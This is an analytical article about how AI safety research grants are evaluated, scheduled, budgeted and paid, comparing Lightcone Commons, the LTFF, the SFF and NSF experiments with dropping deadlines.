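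Before the evaluators see an application, Lightcone staff read it, tag it by topic and give it several ratings of one to five stars. They also add a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote a text. A commenter asked whether staff only check that applications are clear and complete or also judge how much good the project would do, and whether this would affect where the money goes. Nobody seems to have replied. The answer matters even if staff reject nothing, because evaluators choose what to read. An evaluator with hundreds of applications and limited time will probably start with those that have the most stars.

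Lightcone planned to announce the first round's recommendations by about October 23, 2026. Until it publishes them, nobody outside the platform can check how many individuals got money or how often evaluators agreed.

### Conflicts of interest

Several evaluators have other ties to grantmakers or grantees, which are relevant to the worry of the commenter on the LTFF's closure that evaluators would be judging their friends. Four of the seven first-round evaluators (Habryka, Mowshowitz, Soares and Yudkowsky) were also on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list of speculators. Parikh managed two of the funds that were putting money into the round. Katja Grace, who will join in later rounds, is the lead researcher at AI Impacts, for which the SFF recommended $341,000 in its 2023 round.

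None of this is evidence that anyone has acted improperly, and people who know the field well enough to judge it will nearly always have worked with some of the applicants. But an applicant whom these few people dislike has fewer independent sources of funding than the number of programmes suggests. Mowshowitz raised a related worry after his first SFF round. In *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, he noted that most of the money had gone to organisations that explicitly belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. He feared that the movement was becoming "insider-biased", though he thought the SFF was in many ways unusually good by the movement's standards.

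The S-process makes conflicts of interest more serious in one way, because a single evaluator can fund a friend's project without persuading anyone else. But the evaluator can only spend the budget that funders have provided, so funding a friend leaves less for other projects.

SFF evaluators declare their conflicts of interest at the start of a round, and the other evaluators vote on whether a conflicted evaluator should stay out of a decision. If an evaluator is also a speculator, the software removes her scores when it values her own fast-track grant, because she could otherwise increase her budget by scoring it highly.

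Lightcone Commons relies more on openness. Funders can see the rankings, read most of the evaluators' reasoning and stop following anyone they don't trust. If a funder already employs an evaluator, Habryka suggests paying the 2% to the employer or waiving it. His launch announcement mentions no rule about staying out of decisions on friends or colleagues.

Openness works less well for the people the platform most wants to attract, who are rich and new to the field. They can see that an evaluator ranked a project first, but not that the two founders once shared a house. Evaluators can also use pseudonyms or limit who sees their explanations. Both have good uses, such as protecting sensitive information, but they make conflicts of interest harder to spot. Lightcone could fix much of this by asking evaluators to declare their connections next to each ranking. Evaluators could then keep judging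 the people they know best, and funders could decide how much to discount their opinions.

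## How long an applicant waits under rolling and closed windows

A researcher who has finished a proposal may have to wait for the next deadline and then for the decision. The wait for the deadline can easily be longer, and a funder's promise to answer within a set number of weeks after the deadline doesn't cover it.

### From a finished proposal to a decision

Suppose a funder sets a deadline every *T* months and announces its decisions *D* months after each one. Someone who finishes a proposal just before a deadline waits *D* months. Someone who finishes just after a deadline waits *T* months for the next one, and then another *D* months. If people finish their proposals evenly over time, they wait half of *T* on average before a deadline comes round. So:

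shortest wait = *D*

mean wait = *T*/2 + *D*

longest wait = *T* + *D*

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 deadline was April 22, and the fund expected to announce results in September, about five months later. If next year's deadline falls at the same time of year, *T* is 12 and *D* is 5.

Lightcone Commons announced a round every three months, with decisions two months after the deadline. It plans a faster second round, with applications due three weeks before the round closes.

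| Calendar | *T* (months) | *D* (months) | Shortest wait | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 12 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Lightcone Commons, as announced | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Lightcone Commons, second-round plan | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

When deadlines are a year apart, a small delay in applying can add about a year to the wait. Someone who missed the Survival and Flourishing Fund's deadline by a day would probably get a main-round decision in September 2027.

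People don't finish proposals evenly over time. Those who know about a deadline can aim for it, which lowers the mean wait. But if a training programme ends a week after the deadline, everyone who goes on from it to independent work will wait almost as long as possible.

The formulas don't apply to a one-off closed window, because there is no next deadline. Someone who finished a proposal the day after Lightspeed Grants closed would have waited three years for Habryka's next general round.

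### Can Lightcone Commons answer in two months?

A commenter on *Lightcone Commons* worked out the same range of two to five months, and called it slower than other major grantmakers and much slower than the startup world. Habryka replied that only the first round would close to new applications, and that the average wait would then be about two months. He also hoped to switch to monthly rounds, probably in early 2027, and thought this would cut the average to two or three weeks.

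With a round every three months, applicants wait an average of 1.5 months for the deadline, so an average total wait of two months leaves half a month for the decision. Under the launch announcement, decisions were to take two months, and anyone who missed the August 23 deadline could expect an answer by about January 23, so the commenter's calculation was correct for the published schedule. The three weeks planned for the second round come much closer to Habryka's figure, if applicants hear when the round closes.

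His figure for monthly rounds is harder to reach. Applicants wait about 15 days on average for the deadline, so a mean of three weeks would leave six days between the deadline and the decision. A mean of two weeks would require a decision a day before the deadline. Only the upper end of his range is possible, unless many people get a faster answer some other way.

Six days may be workable, because evaluators can read applications as they arrive and keep their rankings from one monthly round to the next. However, they would have less than a week to consider an application that came in on the last day, and most of them have other jobs.

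The first round doesn't settle the question, because ten weeks after the deadline only Manifold Markets was publicly known to have heard.

Habryka also said he would be surprised if Lightcone Commons didn't become the fastest funder of its size by a wide margin. This seems plausible, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round is far slower, and BlueDot, which answers within days or weeks, expects to give away about a quarter as much as Lightcone Commons.

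### Queues under rolling applications

With rolling applications, *T* is zero and nobody waits for a deadline. They wait for the people ahead of them instead.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, shows how long this takes:

average wait = applications waiting ÷ applications decided per month

If a rolling fund has 300 applications waiting and decides 100 a month, the average wait is three months. This is nearly as long as the mean wait under Lightcone Commons' announced schedule, even though the rolling fund never closes to applications.

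The law describes a queue that stays about the same length. If 120 new applications arrive each month and the fund still decides only 100, the queue grows by 20 a month. After half a year, 420 people are waiting, and someone who joins the end of the queue will wait 4.2 months. Applicants can't see this change because the application page looks the same.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received about 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. To answer in 21 days on average, it could have no more than about 24 applications waiting at the 2021 rate, or about 62 at the 2023 rate. During a later discussion of its delays, it had more than 100 applications waiting. If it was deciding 90 a month, the average wait was at least 34 days.

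Asya Bergal explains in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* why it was hard to decide more applications. Managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week on the fund, alongside another job. Rolling applications meant they had to keep more regular hours and track a separate deadline for each applicant. Bergal had become a bottleneck because she assigned the applications and gave a second opinion on those that only one manager had read, which was most of them.

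Quick rejections wouldn't have helped much either, because fewer than 10% of the LTFF's applications in one month were obvious rejections and the rest needed some investigation.

A shortage of money can also make applicants wait. In the summer of 2023, the LTFF put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that had met its funding bar, because it didn't know how much it would raise. These applications had already been evaluated, so more evaluators wouldn't have gotten the applicants an answer any sooner.

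### The Long-Term Future Fund's 21-day target

When the LTFF switched to rolling applications in 2021, *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* set a target of deciding most applications within 21 days and all of them within 42 days. The fund missed the 21-day target between January 2022 and April 2023, when its median response time was 29 days.

Bergal put the mean wait at 54 days across the fund's whole history, though she warned that this number was very unstable. A mean so far above the median suggests that a few applicants waited far longer than the rest. For example, if nine applicants out of ten waited 29 days, the tenth would have to wait about nine months to bring the mean up to 54.

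The fund's published response times changed over time and weren't always consistent across its web pages. The LTFF later promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. But a version of EA Funds' *Open Positions* from when the LTFF was looking for a full-time chair gave 21 days as the usual time for grants.

EA Funds later gave newer figures for all its funds together. Among people who had applied in the previous 90 days, the mean wait was 25 days and the median 20, which would make the 21 days about right. One applicant pointed out that nobody in this group can have waited longer than 90 days, so the figures leave out the longest waits. The applicant suggested looking only at applications sent at least three months earlier, reporting how many were still unanswered, and giving the wait at several percentiles, such as the 50th and 95th. It would help if other funders did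 this too, because someone planning their rent needs the 95th percentile more than the median.

The LTFF's slow rolling applications were still probably faster than the rounds they replaced. A commenter on *You can talk to EA Funds before applying* quotes the planned calendar for 2021 and 2022, which had a deadline every 115 days on average and decisions 26 days after each. The mean wait from a finished proposal to a decision would have been:

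115/2 + 26 = 83.5 days

That is a month longer than the 54-day mean Bergal reported. The comparison isn't perfect, since her mean includes some applications from the old rounds, and the planned dates might have slipped. But people who complained about the LTFF's delays counted from the day they applied, and under the old system many of them would still have been waiting for a deadline.

The commenter had found both the calendar and the faster response times but couldn't tell which applied. The answer mattered because one of the deadlines was the next day.

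In early 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) tried rounds again, partly to give applicants a predictable date. It promised an answer by March 31 to everyone who applied by February 15, which makes *D* about a month and a half. It expected to move most of the promising applications it already had into the new round, so someone who had applied at the start of December, expecting a rolling decision, could have waited four months.

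Much the same thing happened when the fund closed in 2026 and shared its pending applications with Lightcone Commons. People who had applied to a rolling fund were now also waiting for a round to end.

### Priority deadlines and fast tracks

Some programmes keep a deadline but try to answer applicants quickly. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announced such a round on June 29. People who applied by July 13 were guaranteed a priority review, and others could apply later while money remained. The three reviewers made decisions on a rolling basis and aimed to finish by July 28.

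On this schedule, someone who applied on the first day would wait at most 29 days, and someone who applied on July 13 would wait at most 15. Later applicants might hear sooner but risked applying after the money had run out. The round offered grants of $5,000 to $50,000.

To decide all 581 applications in 29 days, the reviewers had to get through about 20 a day without a day off, or nearly seven each if they split them up. They could perhaps keep this up for a month, but a rolling fund would need many more people to do it all year.

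Another option is a fast track. If a share *p* of applicants get an answer after *F* months and the rest wait for the round, then:

mean wait = *p* × *F* + (1 − *p*) × (*T*/2 + *D*)

Lightcone Commons has a target of one or two weeks for fast-track grants, so *F* is about a third of a month. With its three-month rounds and two months for decisions, the mean wait would fall from 3.5 months to 1.9 if half of all applicants got a fast answer.

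But the target covers only successful applicants. If 16% of applicants succeed, as in the Lightspeed round, and all of them get a fast answer, the mean wait falls only to 3.0 months because the other 84% wait as long as before. A fast track would also have to give fast rejections to shorten their wait.

Most people who request a fast-track grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund hear back within a few weeks to a month, but the fund sets no date for a reply. It notifies the remaining unsuccessful applicants only after the deadline for fast-track grants, which falls two weeks after the round's main deadline. Someone who applied in late April 2026, just after that year's main deadline, and heard nothing might not get a definite no until about May 2027.

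The LTFF kept a fast track during its 2025 round, but warned that the bar would be substantially higher and that people who used it were less likely to get money. A fast track like this makes sense only if a late grant would be nearly useless.

A fast track helps less in a rolling fund than in one with fixed rounds. In a round, applicants wait partly because the decision date is fixed, so an early decision saves one applicant time without delaying anyone else much. In a rolling fund, they wait because the evaluators are busy. Moving one application to the front makes the applicants it passes wait a little longer, so the average wait stays about the same.

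### Four months of savings

Suppose a researcher has just finished a proposal and has enough money to last four months. After approving a grant, the LTFF typically took three and a half weeks to pay, and Lightcone Commons expects to take up to a month, so this example assumes one month for every funder. A month without income costs the researcher $4,700, about what Gurkenglas received per month.

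The table assumes that the researcher applies as soon as possible and gets the grant.

| Calendar | Time until the money arrives | What it takes to avoid a gap | Longest gap | Income lost in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | 6–18 months | Having applied at least two months ago | 14 months | $65,800 |
| Lightcone Commons, two months to decide | 3–6 months | A deadline within the next month | 2 months | $9,400 |
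| Lightcone Commons, three weeks to decide | 1.7–4.7 months | A deadline within the next 10 weeks | 3 weeks | $3,300 |
| Rolling, answer in one month | 2 months | Applying within two months | None | $0 |
| Rolling, answer in three months | 4 months | Applying today | None | $0 |
| Rolling, answer in four months | 5 months | Having applied a month ago | 1 month | $4,700 |

An applicant with four months of runway can't rely on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, even if they finish the day before the deadline, and would need a fast-track grant. Waiting for the main round would leave them without income for eight months on average, which would cost them $37,600, more than two and a half times Gurkenglas's whole grant.

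Under the schedule Lightcone Commons has announced, the researcher has a one in three chance of getting a decision in time, because a deadline would have to fall within the next month. If decisions took three weeks instead of two months, the chance would rise to about three in four.

People who already have a grant face the same problem. If payment can take six months to arrive after an application, someone on a six-month grant may have to apply for the next grant on the day the first one starts.

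Most applicants don't get the grant. Even in a fairly generous year, the LTFF funded only 30% of applications. If a rejection comes after three months, the researcher has one month left to find a job or another funder. Applying to several funders at once is therefore much safer than trying them one after another. As the LTFF's delays grew, Bergal changed its application form to warn people that the fund might miss their deadline and to encourage those in a hurry to apply elsewhere too.

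Researchers who know their plans well in advance can avoid most of the problems caused by waiting if they apply early. An academic commenting on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime! (LTFF & EAIF only)* asked whether they could apply a year before needing the money. One of the LTFF's evaluators was comfortable funding a project 6 to 12 months ahead. However, the post's author thought the fund would typically wait to see how the person's plans developed, unless there was a convincing reason to commit early, such as long lead times in academia. Someone whose grant is about to run out should probably explain that too.

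### People who stopped waiting

A past LTFF grantee, commenting on the switch to rolling applications, knew of people who would have applied but found no round open and moved on to work they considered less valuable. This account is second-hand and gives no number, but a funder would find it hard to count these people because they never applied.

EA Funds makes a similar point in its announcement of the Transformative AI Fund, arguing that people who can't get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead, even if they could have done more good with their original project. EA Funds gives no examples and was asking for donations at the time, but the claim is plausible for people who need a steady income.

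The first-hand accounts mostly describe unanswered emails. One LTFF applicant waited four months, got no reply to emails, and found this disrespectful. Another applied at the end of April 2023 and wrote twice over the following months without an answer. Someone at the fund later saw a public comment about it and apologised for missing the emails. A third applicant had a very slow decision and poor communication from the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund, in spring 2023. None of them mentioned taking another job while waiting, so their accounts give no indication of how many researchers the field loses to long waits.

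EA Funds had some evidence that the problem was small. Few people formally withdrew their applications, and a staff member was fairly sure that the slow process explained at most 5% of the withdrawals. People who filled in an anonymous feedback form rated the processing time 4.58 out of 5.

Neither figure is very convincing. Someone who takes a job while waiting has little reason to withdraw the application, and staff couldn't say what share of applicants filled in the form. But the high score fits with the gap between the LTFF's mean and median. Most people got an answer reasonably quickly and had nothing to complain about, while a few waited for months.

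Another commenter, who had raised a lot of money for nonprofits, guessed that funders outside this field usually take three to six months, and that an answer within two months is faster than about 80% of them. By that standard, even the LTFF at its slowest was respectably fast. But most of those funders give to organisations, which can usually pay their staff from other income while they wait. Independent researchers often have no other income, so it is fairer to compare the LTFF with an employer who is considering hiring them.

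## Preparing an application and receiving the money

Applicants can do little about how long a funder takes, but they can make its decision easier by proposing a small project with a clear result rather than a large one. Zhang and colleagues explain that the LTFF liked Joshua Clymer's $1,500 request, even though he had never done a technical safety project, because it was cheap and tractable and dealt with an obvious problem.

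### The smallest useful project

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a probe can detect when a language model says something false. In the smallest useful version of the project, which might take three months, the researcher trains one probe on one model with public weights and compares it with asking a model to judge the same statements. The full version takes six months. It starts with the same work, then adds larger models and other kinds of falsehood, so a funder who pays only for the smallest version still gets an answer.

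Some useful projects are even smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes proposals that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. The fund changed details to protect the applicants and doesn't reveal which proposals it accepted. One applicant with a full-time job in industry requested $6,000 for weekend work to replace parts of a sparse autoencoder with readable Python programs.

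Applicants who ask for more money have to show what the extra would pay for. According to the ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*, a researcher who does good work with $100,000 might not be able to use millions productively, so the fund considers both past work and what additional money would achieve. In the example, the applicant should explain why a probe that works on one model might fail on another, because otherwise the evaluator has little reason to fund months four to six.

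### A minimum and a full budget

This budget is for someone who could earn $120,000 a year in industry. Pay is 70% of that, the rate the LTFF often offered. Another 30%, the middle of Habryka's range of 20 to 40%, covers the extra costs of self-employment. The computing figures are the amounts that Clymer and Andrei Alexandru received.

| Item | Minimum, 3 months | Full, 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, before income tax | $21,000 | $42,000 |
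| Payroll taxes, health insurance and administration | $6,300 | $12,600 |
| Computing | $1,500 | $11,300 |
| Reserve of one month's pay and related costs | – | $9,100 |
| Costs | $28,800 | $75,000 |
| Sponsor's fee, 5% of the grant | $1,516 | $3,947 |
| Request | $30,316 | $78,947 |

The 5% fee is an assumption, borrowed from Lightcone Commons. Funders there pay the fee on top of the grant, so this applicant would ask for only $75,000. If a fiscal sponsor takes its fee out of the grant, the applicant needs to ask for:

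request = costs ÷ (1 − fee)

At a 10% fee, the full request would be $83,333. Applicants should find out the fee before setting a budget and check whether the funder limits it. According to its *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, Coefficient Giving typically caps indirect costs at 15% of direct costs for organisations other than universities. A sponsor's fee may count towards this cap.

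Some funders will object to the reserve. Coefficient Giving also expects organisations with a grant for a specific project to return unspent money or ask for an extension. The reserve is therefore better described as a seventh month of research while the applicant waits for a decision on the next grant.

The full request is high compared with Joseph Bloom's $50,000 for six months. Without the reserve, and with only $1,500 for computing, the costs would be $56,100, and an evaluator might well offer about that much. The LTFF fairly regularly offered people less than they asked for. Stating a minimum makes this easier, because the evaluator doesn't have to guess whether the project could still go ahead with less money.

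Separate budget lines help for the same reason. Bergal and colleagues report a $20,000 grant to David Reber, a PhD student, to free up time for reading about AI safety and finding mentors. The fund refused to pay for a full release from his teaching because it thought teaching was probably useful to him and wasn't confident enough in his research.

### What to write and whom to name

At the Long-Term Future Fund, the manager who investigated an application scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the average had to exceed a threshold, which was 2.9 in 2023, up from between 2.0 and 2.5 earlier. Scores of 4 from the investigator and 1 from a colleague average 2.5, which would have passed at a threshold of 2.0 but failed at 2.9. An applicant therefore needs to convince the investigator and give them something to show a sceptical colleague.

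The form on *Lightcone Commons* asks what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, then asks for some logistical details. A good answer to the second question includes a result and a date. The researcher in the example could promise to publish the code and a comparison on 2,000 labelled statements by the end of month three, with an analysis of where the probe fails if it performs worse in the comparison. It also helps to mention any small test they have already run and explain why they need a grant instead of a job or a training programme.

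An application doesn't need many pages. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, by a guest manager of one of its funds, recommends a quick, unpolished application that takes less than two hours once the plan exists. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* gives the time as "less than 1h". An application is too long if the evaluator has to search for the research question, the first result or the budget. An applicant who is still polishing in the third week has probably spent too long on it, and could have used that time for a first experiment.

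Applicants also have to show that they can do the work. Philip Thomas, a professor, received $250,000 to hire a software developer, but the evaluator's main worry was that he had very little experience hiring and managing engineers. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs websites for the field, received the $99,330 it asked for after a vote, although some LTFF managers thought its roughly 15 projects were too many for it to handle well.

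Referees matter most when the evaluator can't judge the research. When Habryka recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, he relied mainly on positive references and her contributions to other discussions, because he found her mathematical work on alignment too dense to assess closely. ACX Grants (2025), a general programme that the blogger Scott Alexander runs, turned down some good ideas partly because its evaluators couldn't investigate them deeply enough. A referee who can explain the project in plain words may prevent such a rejection.

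A newcomer can name a mentor in the application. For example, Habryka had little information about Aysajan Eziz, who received $45,000 for nine months, but Eziz was going to work with John Wentworth, whose research Habryka admired. A referee who has seen the applicant do research is usually better than a more famous one who has met them once.

### Acceptance rates

| Programme | Applications | Funded | Share |
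|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% |
| LTFF, March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
| Grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% |

*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* gives the 2020 figures. By its own rough count, the LTFF made 196 grants from about 911 applications in calendar year 2023, or 22%.

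These rates aren't directly comparable. ACX Grants also funds work on things like organ donation and asteroid hunting, so its 6% is a poor guide to an interpretability proposal's chances. The LTFF's 825 applications include 153 that it rejected without a full evaluation. Someone with a serious AI safety project can probably ignore those, which raises the rate to 24%. On the same basis, the rate was 54% in the second half of 2021, so an applicant's chances depend a lot on how much money the funder has and who else is applying.

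### Applying to several funders

If each application has a chance *p* of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

They aren't independent, because a weak proposal is weak everywhere. Suppose 30% of proposals are strong and have a 50% chance with each funder, while the rest have a 6% chance. The average is still 19%, but extra applications help less:

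| Applications | Independent, 6% each | Independent, 19% each | Strong and weak proposals, 19% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 17% | 47% | 38% |
| 5 | 27% | 65% | 48% |

In the last column, someone with three rejections has only about a 9% chance with the next funder, because a proposal rejected three times is probably one of the weak ones. It then makes sense to show the proposal to a critical colleague and revise it before reapplying.

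Funders also share evaluators. Habryka and Coefficient Giving's Jake Mendel both helped evaluate AI proposals for ACX Grants in 2025, so the same person may evaluate a project for more than one funder.

One reason not to tailor the request to each funder is that the same person may read two applications for the same project, one saying it is about deception and the other that it is about making models more useful. A request for exactly the maximum grant also suggests tailoring if the costs don't explain the figure. Bergal worried that funding undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the fund's priorities, so evaluators look out for this.

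Applicants don't need to share an evaluator's research taste. Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's alignment research, but he still recommended $220,000 for a year of it because the work was good and had sometimes proved him wrong. Applicants can emphasise different parts of a project to different funders, as long as the plan and costs stay the same.

Applicants should tell each funder about their other applications. One sentence is enough, such as "I have asked X for the same six months, and will reduce this request if they pay for any of it." One LTFF applicant asked for a year's stipend for biosecurity research, then got most of the money elsewhere while the fund was still evaluating the request. The applicant asked LTFF for the difference and received $17,000.

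### From approval to payment

A successful applicant should answer the acceptance email at once. When ACX Grants announced its 2025 awards, two of the 42 winners hadn't confirmed that they still wanted the money, and they would lose it if they didn't get in touch by November 1.

The funder then does due diligence by checking that it can legally pay the recipient. Coefficient Giving usually only needs to confirm a US charity's status in a tax database. A foreign nonprofit has to send its founding documents, and the process commonly takes 45 to 90 days. When it sends money abroad, Coefficient Giving also checks the names of key staff against sanctions lists. It has separate guidance for individuals, but an independent researcher with a fiscal sponsor may go through these checks as part of the sponsor's organisation.

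A sponsor that already has its paperwork in order can save time. It needn't be a specialist sponsor. The research group FAR.AI, for example, administered Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid's $40,000 grant. A sponsor might also have shortened the wait for a decision from EA Funds, which gave priority to registered charities after its pause in grantmaking.

Between May 2023 and March 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) recommended $6.29 million in grants and paid out $5.36 million, though it may have paid some of the remainder later. In its 2025 round, the fund allowed a month between its last decisions and most of its payments.

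Researchers shouldn't start spending before a grant's official start date. For Coefficient Giving's grants, this is by default the day the last party signs, and the grant doesn't cover earlier expenses. Someone who rents chips the week before may have to pay for them personally.

### Tax

US funders don't usually withhold federal income tax from stipends. NOPI's *Tax Treatment of Stipends, Awards, Fellowships, and Honoraria* explains that recipients must pay it themselves, along with self-employment tax if it applies, and may have to make quarterly estimated payments. The $42,000 of pay in the example therefore has to cover these taxes as well as living expenses.

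The payment date can also affect the recipient's taxes. Social Good Fund's *Form 1099 Reporting*, guidance from a fiscal sponsor, counts a payment in the year it goes out, even if the contractor did the work the year before. If a six-month grant arrives in late December, the recipient may have to report it all as that year's income, although most of the computing bills come later. It is worth asking an accountant before agreeing on a payment date.

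People outside the US may owe no US tax on a grant. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds anthropology research, says its grants aren't subject to US tax if the recipient isn't normally a US taxpayer and does all the funded work abroad. Even a short research visit to Berkeley could mean that not all the work was done abroad. Recipients may still owe tax at home, though some countries exempt research grants that count as donations rather than pay for services.

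### Countries that are hard to pay

The difference between a donation and pay for services also matters in India, where the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act makes it hard to receive charitable grants from abroad. A researcher there asked whether *Lightcone Commons* could offer a research contract instead. The Act exempts payments for services in the ordinary course of a person's business, and the researcher argued that someone who already did paid research for foreign clients would qualify for this exemption. Lightcone has a company that signs contracts with recipients who aren't charities, so it could perhaps offer such a contract.

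Habryka called this a fair point. Most of his experience was with grants, and he thought paying for services might be much easier. He promised to look into it and consider accepting more applicants from India.

That doesn't yet give Indian researchers a reliable way to get paid. The argument is one applicant's reading of the law, and it may not work for someone leaving a salaried job to start independent research, because they have no existing business. Also, some of Lightcone's funders can make only charitable grants. An applicant in India should get written agreement from Lightcone and advice from a local accountant before giving up other income.

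### Reports and the next grant

Some of Coefficient Giving's grants go through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which needs grant reports in order to comply with the law. Coefficient Giving typically doesn't see these reports or use them to decide on renewals, and it advises organisations to spend as little time on them as possible. Its own staff mostly check progress by phone. If a project is running late, the grantee should ask for an extension at least a month before the grant ends.

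Published results matter more. The LTFF gave Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team published work that used sparse autoencoders to find features in language models. But good work doesn't guarantee renewal. In a fictionalised case from late 2023, the fund narrowly rejected a $50,000 request for research on lie detectors for language models. The applicant's previous grant had gone fairly well, but its results weren't in the top 5% for the year. Around the same time, the fund raised its bar for interpretability grants because other funders and employers had become more interested in the topic.

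The researcher in the example should therefore plan the next application before starting the project. If a decision takes two months and payment takes one more, the researcher has to apply by the end of month three. The minimum version is finished by then, so the researcher can show an evaluator the comparison between the probe and the prompt. The reserve covers one more month if the experiments run late.

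A plan that puts the first publishable result in month six is risky, because a researcher who waits until then to apply goes three months without money. At $9,100 a month, that leaves a gap of $27,300, and the reserve covers only a third of it.

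## Whether a programme should set deadlines

Deadlines make applicants wait, but they also make a grant programme easier to run. Evaluators can compare all the applications, the manager knows how much money there is to divide, and people with other jobs can set aside a few weeks for the work. A deadline also pushes applicants to finish. A programme without deadlines can answer sooner and pay for opportunities that won't last. It may also get fewer weak proposals, since nobody has to submit an unfinished one to meet a deadline.

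### The Long-Term Future Fund's changes of system

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) replaced its application rounds with year-round applications in 2021, and EA Funds told people with urgent projects that they might hear back within a few days. Applications rose from about 18 a month in 2020 to 90 a month in early 2023. Being open all year may have helped, but the field was also growing quickly and had more money, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the change.

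In early 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund went back to rounds and gave three reasons. It wanted to reset its funding bar, because there were more good projects than before and less money for many of them. It also wanted to show donors more clearly what their money achieved. After a round, for instance, a fund can tell a donor which projects another $100,000 would have paid for. Finally, it wanted applicants to know when they would get an answer.

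The third aim was only partly met. The day before the February deadline, the Long-Term Future Fund (2025) said it wasn't sure when the next round would be, but that it would probably be in the next quarter. Anyone who missed the deadline therefore had no date for the next one.

The application form stayed open throughout, and late applications went into the next round. The fund was still accepting applications continuously but deciding on them in batches, which may explain why listings in 2026 again described it as rolling. It doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or how long they waited after the change. It made only 20 grants in 2025, so the trial is weak evidence for or against rounds.

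A round's budget isn't always known in advance either. In February 2019, a large gift more than doubled the Long-Term Future Fund's money to about $1.2 million, more than it had given away in its whole history. The fund extended the deadline by a week and told people who had already applied that they might want to reapply for more (*Major Donation Long Term Future Fund Application Extended*).

EA Funds wants the Transformative AI Fund to stay open at all times because opportunities rarely arrive on a schedule. It also thinks the number of people who start organisations depends on how easy it is to try. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF*, Caleb Parikh writes that he wanted to preserve a well-known place where people with early-stage projects can apply at any time without an introduction.

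### What happened when the NSF dropped its deadlines

The best measurements come from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research. It dropped the deadline for a small earth science programme in 2012 and for four larger ones in April 2015. Those four received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the first 11 months without deadlines, according to *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016), which quotes a report in the journal *Science*. The annual rate therefore fell by 56%, to about 357 proposals.

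The NSF extended the change to engineering and biology in 2018. *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach* (Fox, Chandler and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the results for the agency. The table shows the largest and smallest changes it reports in the number of proposals and the share funded, along with several measures of quality.

| NSF programme | Measure | Before | After |
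|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrologic sciences | Proposals a year | 240 | 88 |
| Cybersecurity, projects moving into practice | Proposals a year | 31 | 20 |
| Molecular and cellular biology | Share funded | 16% | 33% |
| Biological infrastructure | Share funded | 26.5% | 27.4% |
| Engineering | Rated "exceptional" | 13% | 15% |
| Engineering | Rated "underperformed" | 35% | 30% |
| Biology | Rated "very good to excellent" | 29% | 22% |
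| Cybersecurity | Rated in the lowest group | 6% | 14% |

Decisions also came 2% to 24% faster. Proposals arrived more evenly through the year, although some programmes still had small peaks in August or December.

The higher funding rates don't show that proposals got better, because a larger share of applicants will get money if fewer people apply and the budget stays the same. The reviewers' ratings are better evidence of quality, but they went up in engineering and down in biology.

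Even if ratings change as they did in engineering, a programme that drops its deadline can lose some of its best proposals. Suppose a programme receives 1,000 proposals a year, of which 13% are exceptional and 35% are weak. If it loses 35% of its proposals and the ratings change in the same way, exceptional proposals fall from 130 to about 98, and weak ones from 350 to 195. The programme loses a larger share of its weak proposals, but it also loses a quarter of its exceptional ones.

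### Other explanations for the fall

Fox and colleagues rated all the before-and-after comparisons as weak evidence, and none included a test of statistical significance. Some of the fall in 2015 may have come from people hurrying to meet the last deadline that January, leaving fewer proposals for the following months, but this can't explain why numbers stayed low for years.

The biology case is harder to interpret because the NSF changed several rules at about the same time. When it dropped the deadlines, it also stopped requiring short preliminary proposals for some programmes. *NSF Reverses Policy Limiting Grant Proposal Submissions* (Taylor, 2018) reports that in August 2018 the NSF limited each lead scientist to one proposal a year, then lifted the limit in November. Years earlier, two biology divisions had cut their application rounds from two a year to one. According to *A Funding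 Reboot* (Mole), more than 550 scientists complained that this and other changes put young faculty at risk.

Proposals to the NSF as a whole also fell by 17% over about a decade, but those to the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, rose by 11%. A grants administrator quoted in the University of Houston's *Drop in NSF Proposals More Proposals Funded* suggests that universities were turning to other agencies and had fewer tenured staff to write proposals.

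The same article says that the success rate in biology doubled from 18% in 2011 to 36% in 2020. But *NSF BIO Shares Updates on 'No Deadline' Policy Metrics* (Charalambakis, 2024) reports that the rate stayed at about 20% after the deadlines ended. The two figures may cover different years or programmes, so neither is a reliable guide for funders.

Fesler and Fox (2022), in *No-Deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, tried to deal with these problems by comparing programmes that dropped deadlines with similar ones that kept them. For each programme that dropped deadlines, they built a weighted average of those that kept them, which closely matched the programme's numbers before the change. They used any later difference between the programme and this average as their estimate of the effect.

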